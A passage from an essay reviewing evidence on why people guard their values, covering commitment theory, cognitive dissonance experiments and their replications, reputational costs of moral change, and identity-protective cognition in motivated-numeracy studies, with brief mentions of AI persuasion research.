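However, the comparison does not distinguish an evolved commitment device from general learning, because language and planning would also help a learner discover the benefits of being reliable.

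### Do people trust those who do not calculate?

People sometimes distrust a friend who helps only after working out how much they would have to sacrifice. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) asked why people care about others' thoughts as well as their actions. The commitment theory's answer is that someone who weighs the sacrifice before helping may refuse if it is too large.

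Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested this idea in two experiments. In one, participants could choose whether to find out the exact cost of cooperating before they decided. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. Participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Other people trusted the uncalculating cooperators more, and these cooperators did prove more trustworthy than those who had calculated.

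Attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. *Helping and Punishing Without a Second Thought* reports five experiments with a planned total of 13,060 participants. The researchers largely reproduced the finding that people trust those who help without checking the cost. They had expected the same for people who punish a cheat without checking, but did not find it. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one failed attempt to replicate *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. That attempt was part of *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, in which Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 online experiments from the same journal and replicated 14. They tested only one result from each paper, so the failure does not count against everything Jordan and her colleagues found.

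The safest conclusion is that uncalculated help makes people seem trustworthy. This finding did not extend to punishment, so the evidence is weaker for threats than for promises. Trust may be the wrong thing to measure, though, because a threat works if others believe it, even if they don't trust the person who makes it.

The effect of an audience is awkward for the theory, because someone who ignores the cost in public but checks it in private is behaving partly like a mimic. In the theory's favour, the people who did not calculate were more trustworthy, so their display carried some information about character.

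### From keeping a promise to guarding a value

All this evidence is about carrying out commitments, which people can do even if their values change, like the man who promised his brother he would look after the farm. A responder can reject an insulting offer and still not mind becoming a calmer person. So even if selection made people keep their promises, the theory needs a further step to explain why they would refuse a pill that changed what they cared about.

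Its defenders can reply that a commitment is not credible if the person can remove it at will. Suppose that when a low offer arrived, an angry responder could take a pill that removed the anger. The responder would then accept 1, and a proposer who knew about the pill would offer 1. To get 4, the responder must be someone who would refuse the pill.

The reply is sound, but the commitment does not have to be impossible to edit. Let e be the chance that the responder edits it away. A proposer who offers 1 earns 9e on average and one who offers 4 earns 6, so the threat works as long as e is below two-thirds. Now suppose an investor can keep 3 euros or give them to a partner, who receives double that amount and has promised to return 4. Let e now be the chance that the partner edits away the sense of obligation, in which case the investor gets nothing. Investing earns 4(1 − e) on average, which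 is more than 3 only if e is below a quarter. On these figures, a promise requires more stable values than a threat does.

Values can also persist without anyone guarding them. In *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, the anthropologist Daniel Fessler and the philosopher Katinka Quintelier call a commitment subjective when a person values a course of action for its own sake, and objective when backing out would bring external penalties. An objective commitment can hold even if the person's values change. A bomber who has recorded a farewell video faces disgrace if he withdraws, even if he no longer believes in the cause. A subjective commitment lasts only as long as the person values the action, but people can't usually switch off love or anger at will. If they never could, passive persistence would have been enough to sustain the commitment, without an evolved reluctance to switch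 off such feelings.

But people can influence their future motives indirectly, for example by avoiding a tempting colleague or staying away from old drinking companions. Fessler and Quintelier describe an alcoholic who expects his shame to fade and pins his demotion letter to the liquor cabinet to revive it. Such foresight is a form of active guarding, and selection could have favoured it in people whose partners depended on them, if genes can specify a guard for values that each person has to learn.

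But the alcoholic's behaviour may not need a special adaptation. He wants to stay sober and expects to drink if his shame fades, so he tries to maintain it. The angry responder can reason the same way. They don't want the proposer to get away with an insult, which is enough reason to refuse a pill that would let that happen. Selection might therefore have produced the anger, while the refusal to give it up came from the anger and some foresight. The commitment theory would then explain why people have certain values, and a more general account would explain why they guard them.

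A recent model of moral rules gives some support to the idea of commitments that people can't edit. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) asked why people insist on rules such as "always keep your promises" even though they can recognise good exceptions. In the model, people decide whether to contribute to a common project, and others then decide whether to trust them. Some people face real hardship, but others can fake it. Under a flexible rule, anyone who seems to have a good excuse for not contributing keeps their reputation, while under a rigid rule, everyone who fails to contribute loses it.

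Each person's decision depends on their patience, measured from 0 to 1 by how much they value future rewards compared with immediate ones. Suppose that contributing lowers a person's payoff by 0.5, being trusted adds 2, and a false excuse succeeds 40% of the time. People without a real hardship contribute under the rigid rule if their patience is at least 0.5/2, or 0.25. Under the flexible rule, the threshold is 0.5/(0.6 × 2), or about 0.42. People whose patience falls between the two thresholds contribute only under the rigid rule, where excuses are useless. The drawback of the rigid rule is that the most patient people also contribute when hardship makes contributing wasteful.

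"I no longer care about that" is an excuse too, and it is hard to verify. Applied to values, the model suggests that partners might reasonably refuse to accept a change of heart as grounds for breaking a promise. But people in the model obey the rule because they want to be trusted later, not because they are guarding a value. Lie-Panis and colleagues describe rigid rules as a social technology, which a culture could develop and teach. Rigid promise-keeping can therefore exist without an evolved resistance to value change.

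The commitment theory also implies that people should let go of some values more easily than others. A promise protects the person who relies on it, so if the brother sells his share of the farm and releases the man from his promise, the commitment has no further use. The man should then be willing to let his attachment to the farm fade, while someone who guards the farm because he loves it would still resist losing that attachment.

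### Values that nobody can observe

Selection for credibility can act only on values that other people can at least sometimes detect. When q is zero in the ultimatum game, the committed responder gets 0 and the uncommitted one gets 1. The theory therefore predicts that people will strongly guard loyalty, honesty and other traits their partners rely on, but it gives no reason to guard a value that has no outward sign and that nobody depends on.

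On Frank's account, honest people should often be honest even when alone, because partners detect the emotion behind the honesty. A person who felt guilty only in front of witnesses would be a mimic. *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity* (Dolan, 2025) reports a finding that fits this prediction. People were more generous when they knew how their actions would harm others, and the effect seemed to come from guilt more than from fear of being judged. But people could also learn to feel such guilt, so the finding does not show that guilt evolved as a signal.

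The parent's refusal of the pill is a striking example but a poor test of the commitment theory. The theory predicts the refusal, because a parent's love is visible in years of care and the other parent relies on it. However, selection would favour love for one's own children even if nobody else could see it, so parents might refuse the pill even if the theory were wrong.

A better test would use a value that no one else relies on, such as a woman's secret pleasure in solving chess problems in her head. Suppose she could take a pill that replaced it with an equally satisfying love of mental arithmetic. If guarding evolved for credibility, she should be fairly indifferent to the change. If guarding follows from caring about something, she should resist about as strongly as she cares about chess. The drug studies do not settle this. People were especially reluctant to alter empathy and kindness,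 which others rely on, but they were also reluctant to alter their self-confidence, and the researchers did not match the traits for how much people cared about them.

If she did resist, defenders of the commitment theory could say that a disposition that evolved for public values also applies to private ones. But Akdeniz and van Veelen reject a similar argument from their rivals, who explain generosity to strangers as a habit carried over from repeated dealings. They reject it partly because people can tell the two situations apart. Jordan's participants could also tell when others were observing their decisions, and they decided differently when observed. Defenders would therefore need to explain why people adjust to an audience when they help someone but not when they guard a value.

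## Do people guard their values to look consistent?

A person who changes their mind about right and wrong may have to explain the change to everyone who knew their old view. This gives them a reason to stand by their values even if they never promised to keep them. Psychologists disagree about why people try to be consistent. Some think inconsistency is unpleasant in itself, so people try to remove it even when nobody else knows about it. Others think people mainly want to look consistent.

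People can look consistent without being consistent. For example, a politician who has lost faith in a policy can keep defending it in speeches. The wish to look consistent therefore protects what people say more directly than what they care about.

### Festinger's theory of dissonance

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, applied it to people who say something they do not believe. Knowing that one has said it conflicts with one's real opinion, but fits with any reward or threat that prompted it. If D stands for everything that conflicts with the statement and C for everything that fits with it, the total dissonance depends on

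D / (D + C)

Suppose D is 4 for someone who has lied about a dull task. If a small payment makes C equal to 1, the ratio is 0.8, and if a large payment makes C equal to 12, the ratio is 0.25. The person paid less is under more pressure to reduce the dissonance, and can do so by deciding that the task was not so dull. The theory therefore predicts that smaller rewards will change opinions more.

To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith had male students at Stanford spend half an hour putting spools on a tray and another half hour turning pegs. The experimenter then said that his assistant was away and offered some of the students either $1 or $20 to fill in by telling the next participant, a woman who secretly worked for the researchers, that the tasks were fun. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know what the students had been paid asked them to rate the tasks from −5 to +5. The average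 rating was −0.45 among students who had not been asked to lie, −0.05 among those paid $20 to lie, and +1.35 among those paid $1. Each group had 20 students.

In this experiment, dissonance changed an attitude instead of protecting it. The same discomfort could protect a value that fits a person's past behaviour. For example, a woman who gave up a career for a religious duty would find it painful to decide that the duty was unimportant. But if someone pressured her into neglecting the duty, the theory implies that she might come to care about it less.

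Greenwald and Ronis (1978), in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance*, observed that later versions of the theory explained opinion change by a need to preserve self-esteem rather than a need to keep one's thoughts logically consistent. On that view, the students who lied for $1 changed their opinion to avoid seeing themselves as people who mislead others for a trivial sum.

### The impression-management rival

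In 1971, the psychologists James Tedeschi, Barry Schlenker and Thomas Bonoma proposed that participants in such experiments were managing the impression they made. Forsyth, Riess and Schlenker (1977), in *Impression Management Concerns Governing Reactions to a Faulty Decision*, explain that under this theory, people should report a new attitude only when they seem responsible for what they did. This rival theory can also explain the 1959 result, because someone who lied for $20 has an obvious excuse, while someone who lied for $1 can look consistent only by claiming to have liked the task.

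The two theories differ about what people do in private. If people change their attitudes to relieve discomfort, the change should appear even on an anonymous form. If they are managing impressions, the change should shrink when nobody can link the answers to them, and disappear when a false answer would expose them as liars.

Forsyth and colleagues tested this by asking 212 students to write random digits for 20 minutes. The experimenter was either friendly or rude, and said she found the task either interesting or boring. Dissonance theory predicted that students would like the task more if she was rude or called it boring, because they then had less reason for agreeing to do it. Instead, they tended to share her opinion if she was friendly, and her opinion made no difference if she was rude. The pattern was the same whether or not the students signed their questionnaires.

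This result is evidence against dissonance, but it is odd support for impression management, because an answer on an unsigned form can't change what anyone thinks of the student who wrote it. Forsyth and colleagues had expected anonymity to weaken the effect at most, because people still conform somewhat when they are anonymous. A simpler explanation is that the students found a friendly person's opinion more convincing.

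There is better evidence that people sometimes only pretend to change their attitudes. In one experiment, researchers connected participants to a machine that supposedly detected their true attitudes. Participants reported a changed attitude if they thought the machine was unreliable, but not if they thought it could detect a lie.

Schlenker, Leary and colleagues (1980), in *Self-Presentational Analysis of the Effects of Incentives on Attitude Change*, found that participants' attitudes changed more when they thought the people reading their answers had seen what they did. When the setting made participants worry about seeming to have taken a bribe, larger payments produced more change, the reverse of the 1959 result. A participant who claimed to have half agreed all along would not seem to have been bribed. However, the psychologists Herbert Kelman and Reuben Baron had already suggested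 that people feel guiltier about acting against their beliefs for a large sum than for a small one, and they can feel this guilt without an audience.

Schlenker and colleagues also count unconscious habits and imagined audiences as self-presentation. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because someone who is alone can still imagine their mother's disapproval. If people imagine an audience even when alone, there is little difference between wanting to be consistent and wanting to look consistent.

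### A test in 39 laboratories

Researchers later varied how free people felt to refuse, rather than how much they were paid. In 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper asked students to write in favour of banning alcohol on campus. Students reminded that they could refuse changed their attitudes more than those simply told to write. The difference was 2.4 standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology, but each group had only ten students.

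Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment with improvements in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, recruiting 4,898 participants.

1. At least a week beforehand, students rated their agreement with a rise in tuition fees on a scale from 1 to 9.
2. In the laboratory, a computer told them that a university committee was considering a large rise and wanted arguments in favour of it.
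3. The experimenter either told them to start writing or reminded them that they could refuse and asked for their consent.
4. They had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs.
5. They rated the rise again, then reported how free they had felt to refuse and how they had felt while writing.

A third group could also refuse, but wrote about other policies that the committee might examine.

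| Average result | Wrote for the rise, free to refuse | Wrote for the rise, told to write | Wrote about other policies, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to refuse (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Agreement before writing (1–9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Change in agreement | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

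Freedom to refuse made almost no difference to the students' attitudes, although they noticed they had it. But those who argued for the rise moved about half a point further towards it than those who wrote about other policies. They were still firmly opposed, averaging about 2.6 out of 9.

The lack of an effect of choice is a problem for both dissonance theory and impression management. Many dissonance theorists had considered free choice essential, and impression management predicts more change from people who chose freely, because they cannot say that they were only following instructions. Festinger's original dissonance theory fits this result better because it emphasised inconsistency more than choice.

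Students might also have changed their attitudes because they had just thought of some good arguments for higher fees, which would be ordinary persuasion and require no desire for consistency. Or they might have inferred their opinion from what they had written, as the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s. Vaidis and colleagues object that neither process requires the discomfort and conflict that students reported. But the students who felt worst were the least favourable to the fee rise afterwards, and the researchers found no sign that discomfort had caused the change in attitudes. Perhaps those who hated the idea most found the essay unpleasant and also did not change their minds.

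### The dispute over the failed replication

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who study dissonance, objected that the students who were told to write had still felt moderately free. If so, both groups may have felt dissonance, and comparing them would show nothing. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied that participants in the same condition had felt even freer in nine earlier studies, which researchers had still interpreted as support for the theory.

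*From the illusion of choice to actual control* (Pauer, Linne and Erb, 2024) reanalysed the data by how free the students said they had felt. Among those who argued for the rise, only students who reported a lot of freedom shifted their views towards it. But the researchers had not assigned these feelings at random. As Sleegers and colleagues point out, students with strong views may feel less free when writing against them and also be less likely to change them.

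The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that the unrelated task at the start of the session might have weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues answered that people are almost always doing something beforehand, so if a short task could eliminate dissonance, dissonance would rarely occur in daily life.

Their review of 104 earlier studies that used such essays gives the most reason for doubt. The studies averaged fewer than 17 participants per group, but an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology requires 86 per group. None of the studies had that many, and none had registered its analysis in advance. Under these conditions, chance findings can easily fill the literature while failed studies go unpublished.

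Sleegers and colleagues do not think they have refuted dissonance theory. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers said that the difference between the two kinds of essay tends to support the theory's core idea. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues suggest studying inconsistencies that arise outside the laboratory, such as caring about animals while eating meat. A registered replication on that inconsistency has succeeded. Inconsistency may well make people uncomfortable, but the essay experiments are weak evidence that this discomfort is strong enough to control what people value.

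### When Prophecy Fails

The most famous example of people defending a belief against the facts has also come into doubt. In 1954, Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers. When no flood came, Martin announced that the group's goodness had saved the world. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that the believers became more committed and began seeking converts.

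*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed archives to argue that this account is false and that the researchers who wrote it knew it was. The group had sought converts well before the predicted date. One leading member, the physician Charles Laughead, had issued two press releases and lost his job after trying to convert patients. After the prophecy failed, Martin recanted and the group dissolved. The researchers also influenced the events they were studying. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax.

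Other religious groups have not followed the pattern either. Kelly cites studies in which a failed prophecy weakened a Baha'i group and reduced recruiting by Jehovah's Witnesses. Some scholars of religion still argue that groups usually survive such failures. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find and study than those that collapsed.

If Kelly is right, even people who have risked their jobs and reputations on a belief may give it up quickly. But the prophecy was a claim about a date, and people can give up such a claim without changing what they care about. Some of Martin's followers stayed involved with flying saucers and New Age spirituality after leaving her, so they may have dropped the prediction but kept the hopes that had drawn them to it.

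### The price of changing one's moral mind

Inconsistency can damage a reputation. In *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt (2017) ran 15 studies with 5,552 participants on leaders who changed their position. Participants thought leaders were more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support if they had defended their original position on moral rather than practical grounds. People who disliked the new position judged these leaders most harshly, but even those who fully agreed with it thought them hypocritical. Leaders who said a personal experience had transformed them seemed somewhat braver, but no less hypocritical.

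In *Staying the Course* (2022), Charles Dorison, Christopher Umphres and Jennifer Lerner found that people trusted decision-makers who stuck with a failing plan more than those who abandoned it. The decision-makers who persisted also proved more trustworthy, which fits the idea that steadiness signals commitment.

These penalties give people a reason to guard moral values more than tastes or practical opinions. However, a leader can often avoid the penalty by hiding a change in values, which is easier than preventing one. The penalty encourages people to guard the value itself only if they find pretending exhausting or expect others to see through it. The studies also concern public figures, whose past statements are on record. If a private person's views on charity shift over 20 years, others may have forgotten the old ones.

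### Consistency across cultures

If a need for consistency were a fixed part of human nature, it should appear in every culture, though perhaps to different degrees. Most cross-cultural research has used the free-choice method, in which people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. North Americans typically raise their rating of the item they chose and lower their rating of the one they rejected. Steven Heine and Darrin Lehman found in 1997 that Canadians did this but Japanese participants did not. In 2004, Shinobu Kitayama and colleagues found that Japanese participants did change their ratings this way when something reminded them of other people, such as a poster of faces, while Americans did so with or without a reminder.

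These results suggest that culture affects who people mind looking inconsistent to, but the method has a flaw. A choice reveals which item a person already preferred, so if the first ratings were slightly inaccurate, the second ones will tend to match the choice better even if the person's taste hasn't changed. This could produce a false difference between cultures if people in one of them rated the items less accurately at first.

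*Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* proposes avoiding the problem by using the essay data from 18 countries. It predicts stronger effects in more individualistic countries and among people who define themselves more by their own traits than by their relationships. Vaidis and colleagues found that the effects of the essays did not differ by a statistically significant amount between laboratories. But many of the laboratories had fewer than 100 usable participants, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest cultural difference.

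### Does a concern for reputation have to be evolved?

If people do stick to their values partly because others punish inconsistency, selection could have favoured ancestors who hated to contradict themselves. But a child could also learn the same habit from being teased, scolded or caught out.

The update rule that describes how a mouse learns to expect cheese can also show how a child could learn to avoid changing position. Suppose the child's forecast for openly changing position starts at 0, each change brings a penalty of −1, and the learning rate is 0.2. The forecast falls to −0.2 after one penalty, −0.36 after two and about −0.89 after ten. By then the child expects a penalty for any change of position and avoids it, although no gene specifies a dislike of inconsistency.

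The child may also avoid inconsistency in private. If parents often find out later what the child said or did alone, being alone doesn't reliably protect the child, and the habit carries over. A child whose parents never find out can learn to be consistent only around other people. So consistency in private doesn't prove that the habit evolved.

A little evidence suggests that upbringing matters. *Socialization of Dissonance Processes* (Ellithorpe, Ewoldsen and Fazio, 2014) reports that people's dissonance reactions varied with the parenting style they remembered from childhood. But the study relied on memories, had only 109 participants and used the same kind of essay task whose results later failed to replicate. Parents also pass on genes, so the link could partly reflect inheritance rather than upbringing.

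Resistance to changing moral positions would be better evidence of an adaptation if it appeared before children had been punished for changing them, or persisted where people admire a change of heart. Similar behaviour in creatures with no reputation to protect would be evidence against an adaptation. Researchers have reported dissonance-like effects in animals, infants and people with amnesia. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o has also shifted its stated attitudes after writing an essay, though it learned from human text.

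A learned habit might still depend on an evolved dislike of disapproval, with culture determining what people disapprove of. If so, the same sensitivity could make children more willing to change in a community that praised people for rethinking their values.

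## Is guarding a defence of group identity?

Disapproval can also come from a whole group. A rancher who comes to accept that people are warming the climate may lose the trust of neighbours, customers and relatives who think otherwise. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argued that people avoid such losses through identity-protective cognition, which means judging evidence in ways that keep them in line with their group. He argues in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* that the spread of misconceptions about science depends heavily on it. He doubts that many people define themselves by an ideology, and on the website of his Cultural Cognition Project he treats political outlook as a rough indicator of the groups people have ties with.

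### The cost of error and the cost of dissent

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, argue that one citizen's opinion about climate change has too little influence to affect the climate or government policy. But a citizen whose opinion offends their group can lose friends, reputation and work.

Let H be the harm that a bad climate policy would do to a person, and p the chance that their belief decides the policy. Let S be what they would lose if their group rejected them, and q the chance that dissent leads to rejection. Agreeing with the group is then in their interest when

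qS > pH

If H is $50,000 and p is one in ten million, the expected cost of a mistaken belief is half a cent. If S is $10,000 and q is 5%, the expected cost of dissent is $500, or 100,000 times as much. Kahan and his co-authors conclude that protecting one's standing is rational for each person, even though everyone suffers if everyone does it.

This calculation counts only harm to the believer. Someone who cared about each of 330 million fellow citizens a thousandth as much as about themselves would put the cost of error at about $1,650, which is more than the cost of dissent. The calculation also assumes that others know what the believer thinks, but the rancher could change his mind and say nothing.

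Kahan and colleagues stress that few factual beliefs become signs of group membership. Americans don't divide along party lines over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, for example.

### The motivated-numeracy experiment

Kahan expected people who are good with numbers to disagree more than others in public disputes about science, because they are better at finding support for what their group believes. If these disputes came from a poor understanding of the evidence, which is a common explanation, people who are good with numbers should disagree less.

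To test this, Kahan and colleagues recruited 1,111 American adults in 2013 and measured their numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each participant then interpreted a table of results from a fictional study. In one version, the study tested whether a cream helped skin rashes. In the other, it compared crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the correct answer without changing the numbers.

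*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* illustrates this kind of problem with the following figures; the percentages follow from them.

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The table is evidence for the ban, because crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with a ban than of the cities without one. Many people notice that 223 is the largest number and conclude that the ban increased crime.

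In the 2017 paper, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer. More numerate participants did better on the skin cream problem, whatever their politics. On the gun problem, people did better when the correct answer suited their politics. Highly numerate participants were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it suited their politics than if it did not, compared with 25 points for less numerate participants. The 20-point difference between these gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the estimate was imprecise.

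The researchers thought that numerate people had made an effort only when the quick, wrong answer didn't suit them. They then worked through the numbers and found the right answer. When the wrong answer suited them, they accepted it and did little better than anyone else. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) objects that this process involves motivation to reason but no motivated reasoning. A person who checks an unwelcome answer and finds a mistake has reasoned well, even if they would not have checked a welcome one.

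### Attempts to repeat it

*Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, an early replication attempt, found that people's politics biased their answers but that greater numeracy did not increase this bias. When participants had to consider competing interpretations before answering, the more numerate ones were more likely to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs. Gelman (2018), a statistician, published an email in which Kahan objected to calling this a failed replication. Kahan said the new study differed from his in sample size and in how much participants varied in numeracy and ideology.

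Emil Persson and colleagues then ran a large replication with an analysis plan fixed in advance, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). People again tended to give answers that suited their ideology, but Persson's team found no good evidence that numeracy strengthened this tendency, as Kahan's theory predicts it should.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, answered Kahan's objection about samples. They recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, after one of the original researchers agreed that the panel was suitable. Each participant saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved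 accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not it did. On gun control, the political bias was 19 points in the less numerate half of the sample and 2 points in the more numerate half. That is the opposite of the 2017 pattern, although the change with numeracy was not statistically significant.

Stagnaro and colleagues, however, cite one independent team that replicated the original effect in Australia and several others that got mixed results. They count Persson's study as mixed, while *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists it among the failed replications. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* found that people's attitudes biased their judgements, but its evidence on whether numeracy changed this bias was inconclusive. The political bias is therefore much better supported than the claim that numeracy makes it worse.

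A newer test suggests that the difficulty of the problem affects the bias. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, asked participants whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen in German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. Participants saw the same table twice. In the first experiment, with 974 people in Britain, the table came with instructions for calculating the answer the second time, and the bias fell only slightly. In the second experiment, the researchers added the percentages to the table, and the bias fell substantially.

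This is hard to explain on Kahan's account, because the percentages made an unwelcome conclusion easier to see without making it safer to accept. If participants were mainly protecting their identity, they should still have resisted that conclusion. They may instead have relied on what they already believed when the calculation took too much effort. However, Gustafsson and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which clearer differences between the numbers barely reduced the bias.

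### Can prior beliefs explain the gap?

People in different political groups also start with different beliefs about the facts. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argues that this undermines many experiments on the subject. If a table contradicts both what a person's group wants and what the person already believes, the experiment can't show which one caused the biased answer.

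People can judge the same study differently without wanting to protect anything. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that a gun ban increases crime, and Bob thinks there is a 10% chance that it does. Both think a new study is equally likely to be good or worthless. A good study reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time, and a worthless one does so half the time. The study concludes that the ban reduces crime. By the ordinary rules of probability, Ann should now think there is a 26% chance that the study is good, and Bob a 62% chance.

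Ann distrusts the study for the same reason people distrust a bathroom scale that shows they have lost 20 kilos overnight, even though she looks biased. Her confidence that the ban increases crime should still fall, from 90% to 79%, while Bob's falls from 10% to about 5%. Both move towards the study's finding, although they still disagree about the ban and about how good the study was.

*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) quotes Kahan's reply that a person's wish to hold beliefs that fit their identity causes both their prior beliefs and their judgement of new evidence. Ann's 90% might itself be the result of years of identity protection, or she might have learned it from people she had good reason to trust. We can't tell which from her answer to one table.

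Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effects of prior beliefs and politics statistically. Participants were 6 percentage points more likely to be correct when the answer fitted their prior beliefs and, after controlling for those beliefs, about 8 points more likely when it fitted their politics. This suggests that prior beliefs are not the whole explanation, but it is not decisive. A few survey questions cannot measure prior beliefs perfectly, so the apparent effect of politics could reflect beliefs the questions missed.

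In other settings, prior beliefs alone seem to explain how people misread evidence. Shortly before the 2020 election, Maguire and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. They found no sign that Democrats and Republicans read the tables in line with their politics. Yet 86% of participants interpreted another table as showing that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19 than with influenza, whatever the numbers in their version showed. Nobody would have lost friends over a wrong answer about coughs, so a defence of group identity is unlikely to explain this result.

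### Do people move towards the evidence?

A strong drive to protect group beliefs might make people reject unwelcome evidence, or even hold the challenged belief more firmly. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported such a "backfire effect" in 2010, when a correction made conservatives more confident that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the effect in more than 10,000 participants across 52 issues, many of them politically charged. They concluded that people generally accept factual corrections, even when these challenge their ideology.

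The political scientist Alexander Coppock analysed a large set of survey experiments in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) and likewise found that arguments about policy usually moved people on opposite sides in the same direction, by similar small amounts. This parallel movement, which Ann and Bob also show, explains how people can keep disagreeing even though both sides respond to evidence.

Conversations with AI systems can produce larger changes. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with the language model GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. The participants' confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

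Support for a presidential candidate marks group membership more reliably than belief in a conspiracy theory does. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues reported that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved Harris supporters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around 10 points. People could therefore be persuaded on questions tied to their loyalties, though much less so in the American race.

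These results count against the idea that group members are closed to evidence, but they don't rule out the incentives Kahan describes. A participant talking to a chatbot or filling in a survey has no neighbours watching. Repeating the conversations in front of members of the participant's own party would be a better test of those incentives. The studies are also less independent than they may appear, because Rand helped write the prior-belief critique, the 2023 replication and both papers on AI dialogue.

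### Beliefs as signals of loyalty

*Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) describes politically biased reasoning as a way to maintain beliefs that signify loyalty to important groups. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby offered an evolutionary explanation for such beliefs in his 2017 essay *Coalitional Instincts*. Ancestors in strong alliances had an advantage over those without allies, so selection could have favoured a readiness to adopt and defend the beliefs that mark an alliance. Tooby thought strange beliefs would mark an alliance better than sensible ones, because outsiders also hold the sensible ones.

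Suppose 60% of a group's members hold an odd belief that only 2% of outsiders share. Hearing a stranger express it multiplies the odds that they are a member by 30. If the chance was 10% beforehand, it rises to about 77%. A belief that 95% of both groups hold would leave the odds unchanged. This difference could explain why some groups defend claims that look absurd to outsiders.

But a person can express a belief without holding it, so this account has the same problem with mimics as the commitment theory. Expressing an odd belief may make other groups distrust the speaker, which makes the signal more convincing, but this happens whether or not the speaker is sincere. At least some people do profess more than they believe. In experiments published in 2015, John Bullock and colleagues paid Americans for correct answers to factual questions about politics, and the gap between Democrats' and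 Republicans' answers shrank by more than half.

Some evidence suggests that people readily form and notice alliances. In experiments published in 1971, Henri Tajfel and colleagues told schoolboys that they belonged to a group on trivial grounds, such as which of two painters they preferred. The boys gave more money to members of their own group, without knowing who they were. In 2001, Robert Kurzban, Tooby and Leda Cosmides found that people who watched an argument between two teams remembered speakers partly by race. They relied less on race when shirt colours marked the teams, which suggests that they were tracking alliances.

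These findings are consistent with an evolved sensitivity to groups, but schoolboys and adults have had years to learn that group membership matters. The experiments measured generosity and memory, and didn't test whether people distort evidence to suit their allies. Kahan's argument requires only that the incentives exist, because people could learn to avoid unwelcome conclusions as a child learns to avoid changing position. Language models told to adopt a political identity can show a similar bias, presumably because they learned it from human text.

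The beliefs themselves are clearly learned, since no gene could specify a position on nuclear waste. Natural selection might have given people a general desire to belong, or a more specific tendency to treat shared beliefs as badges of group membership. We would have better support for the specific tendency if children distorted evidence to fit a new group's beliefs before anyone had rewarded them for agreeing or punished them for dissenting. It would also help to find that people protect these beliefs more than equally rewarded habits that don't signal loyalty.

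### Defending a fact and defending a value

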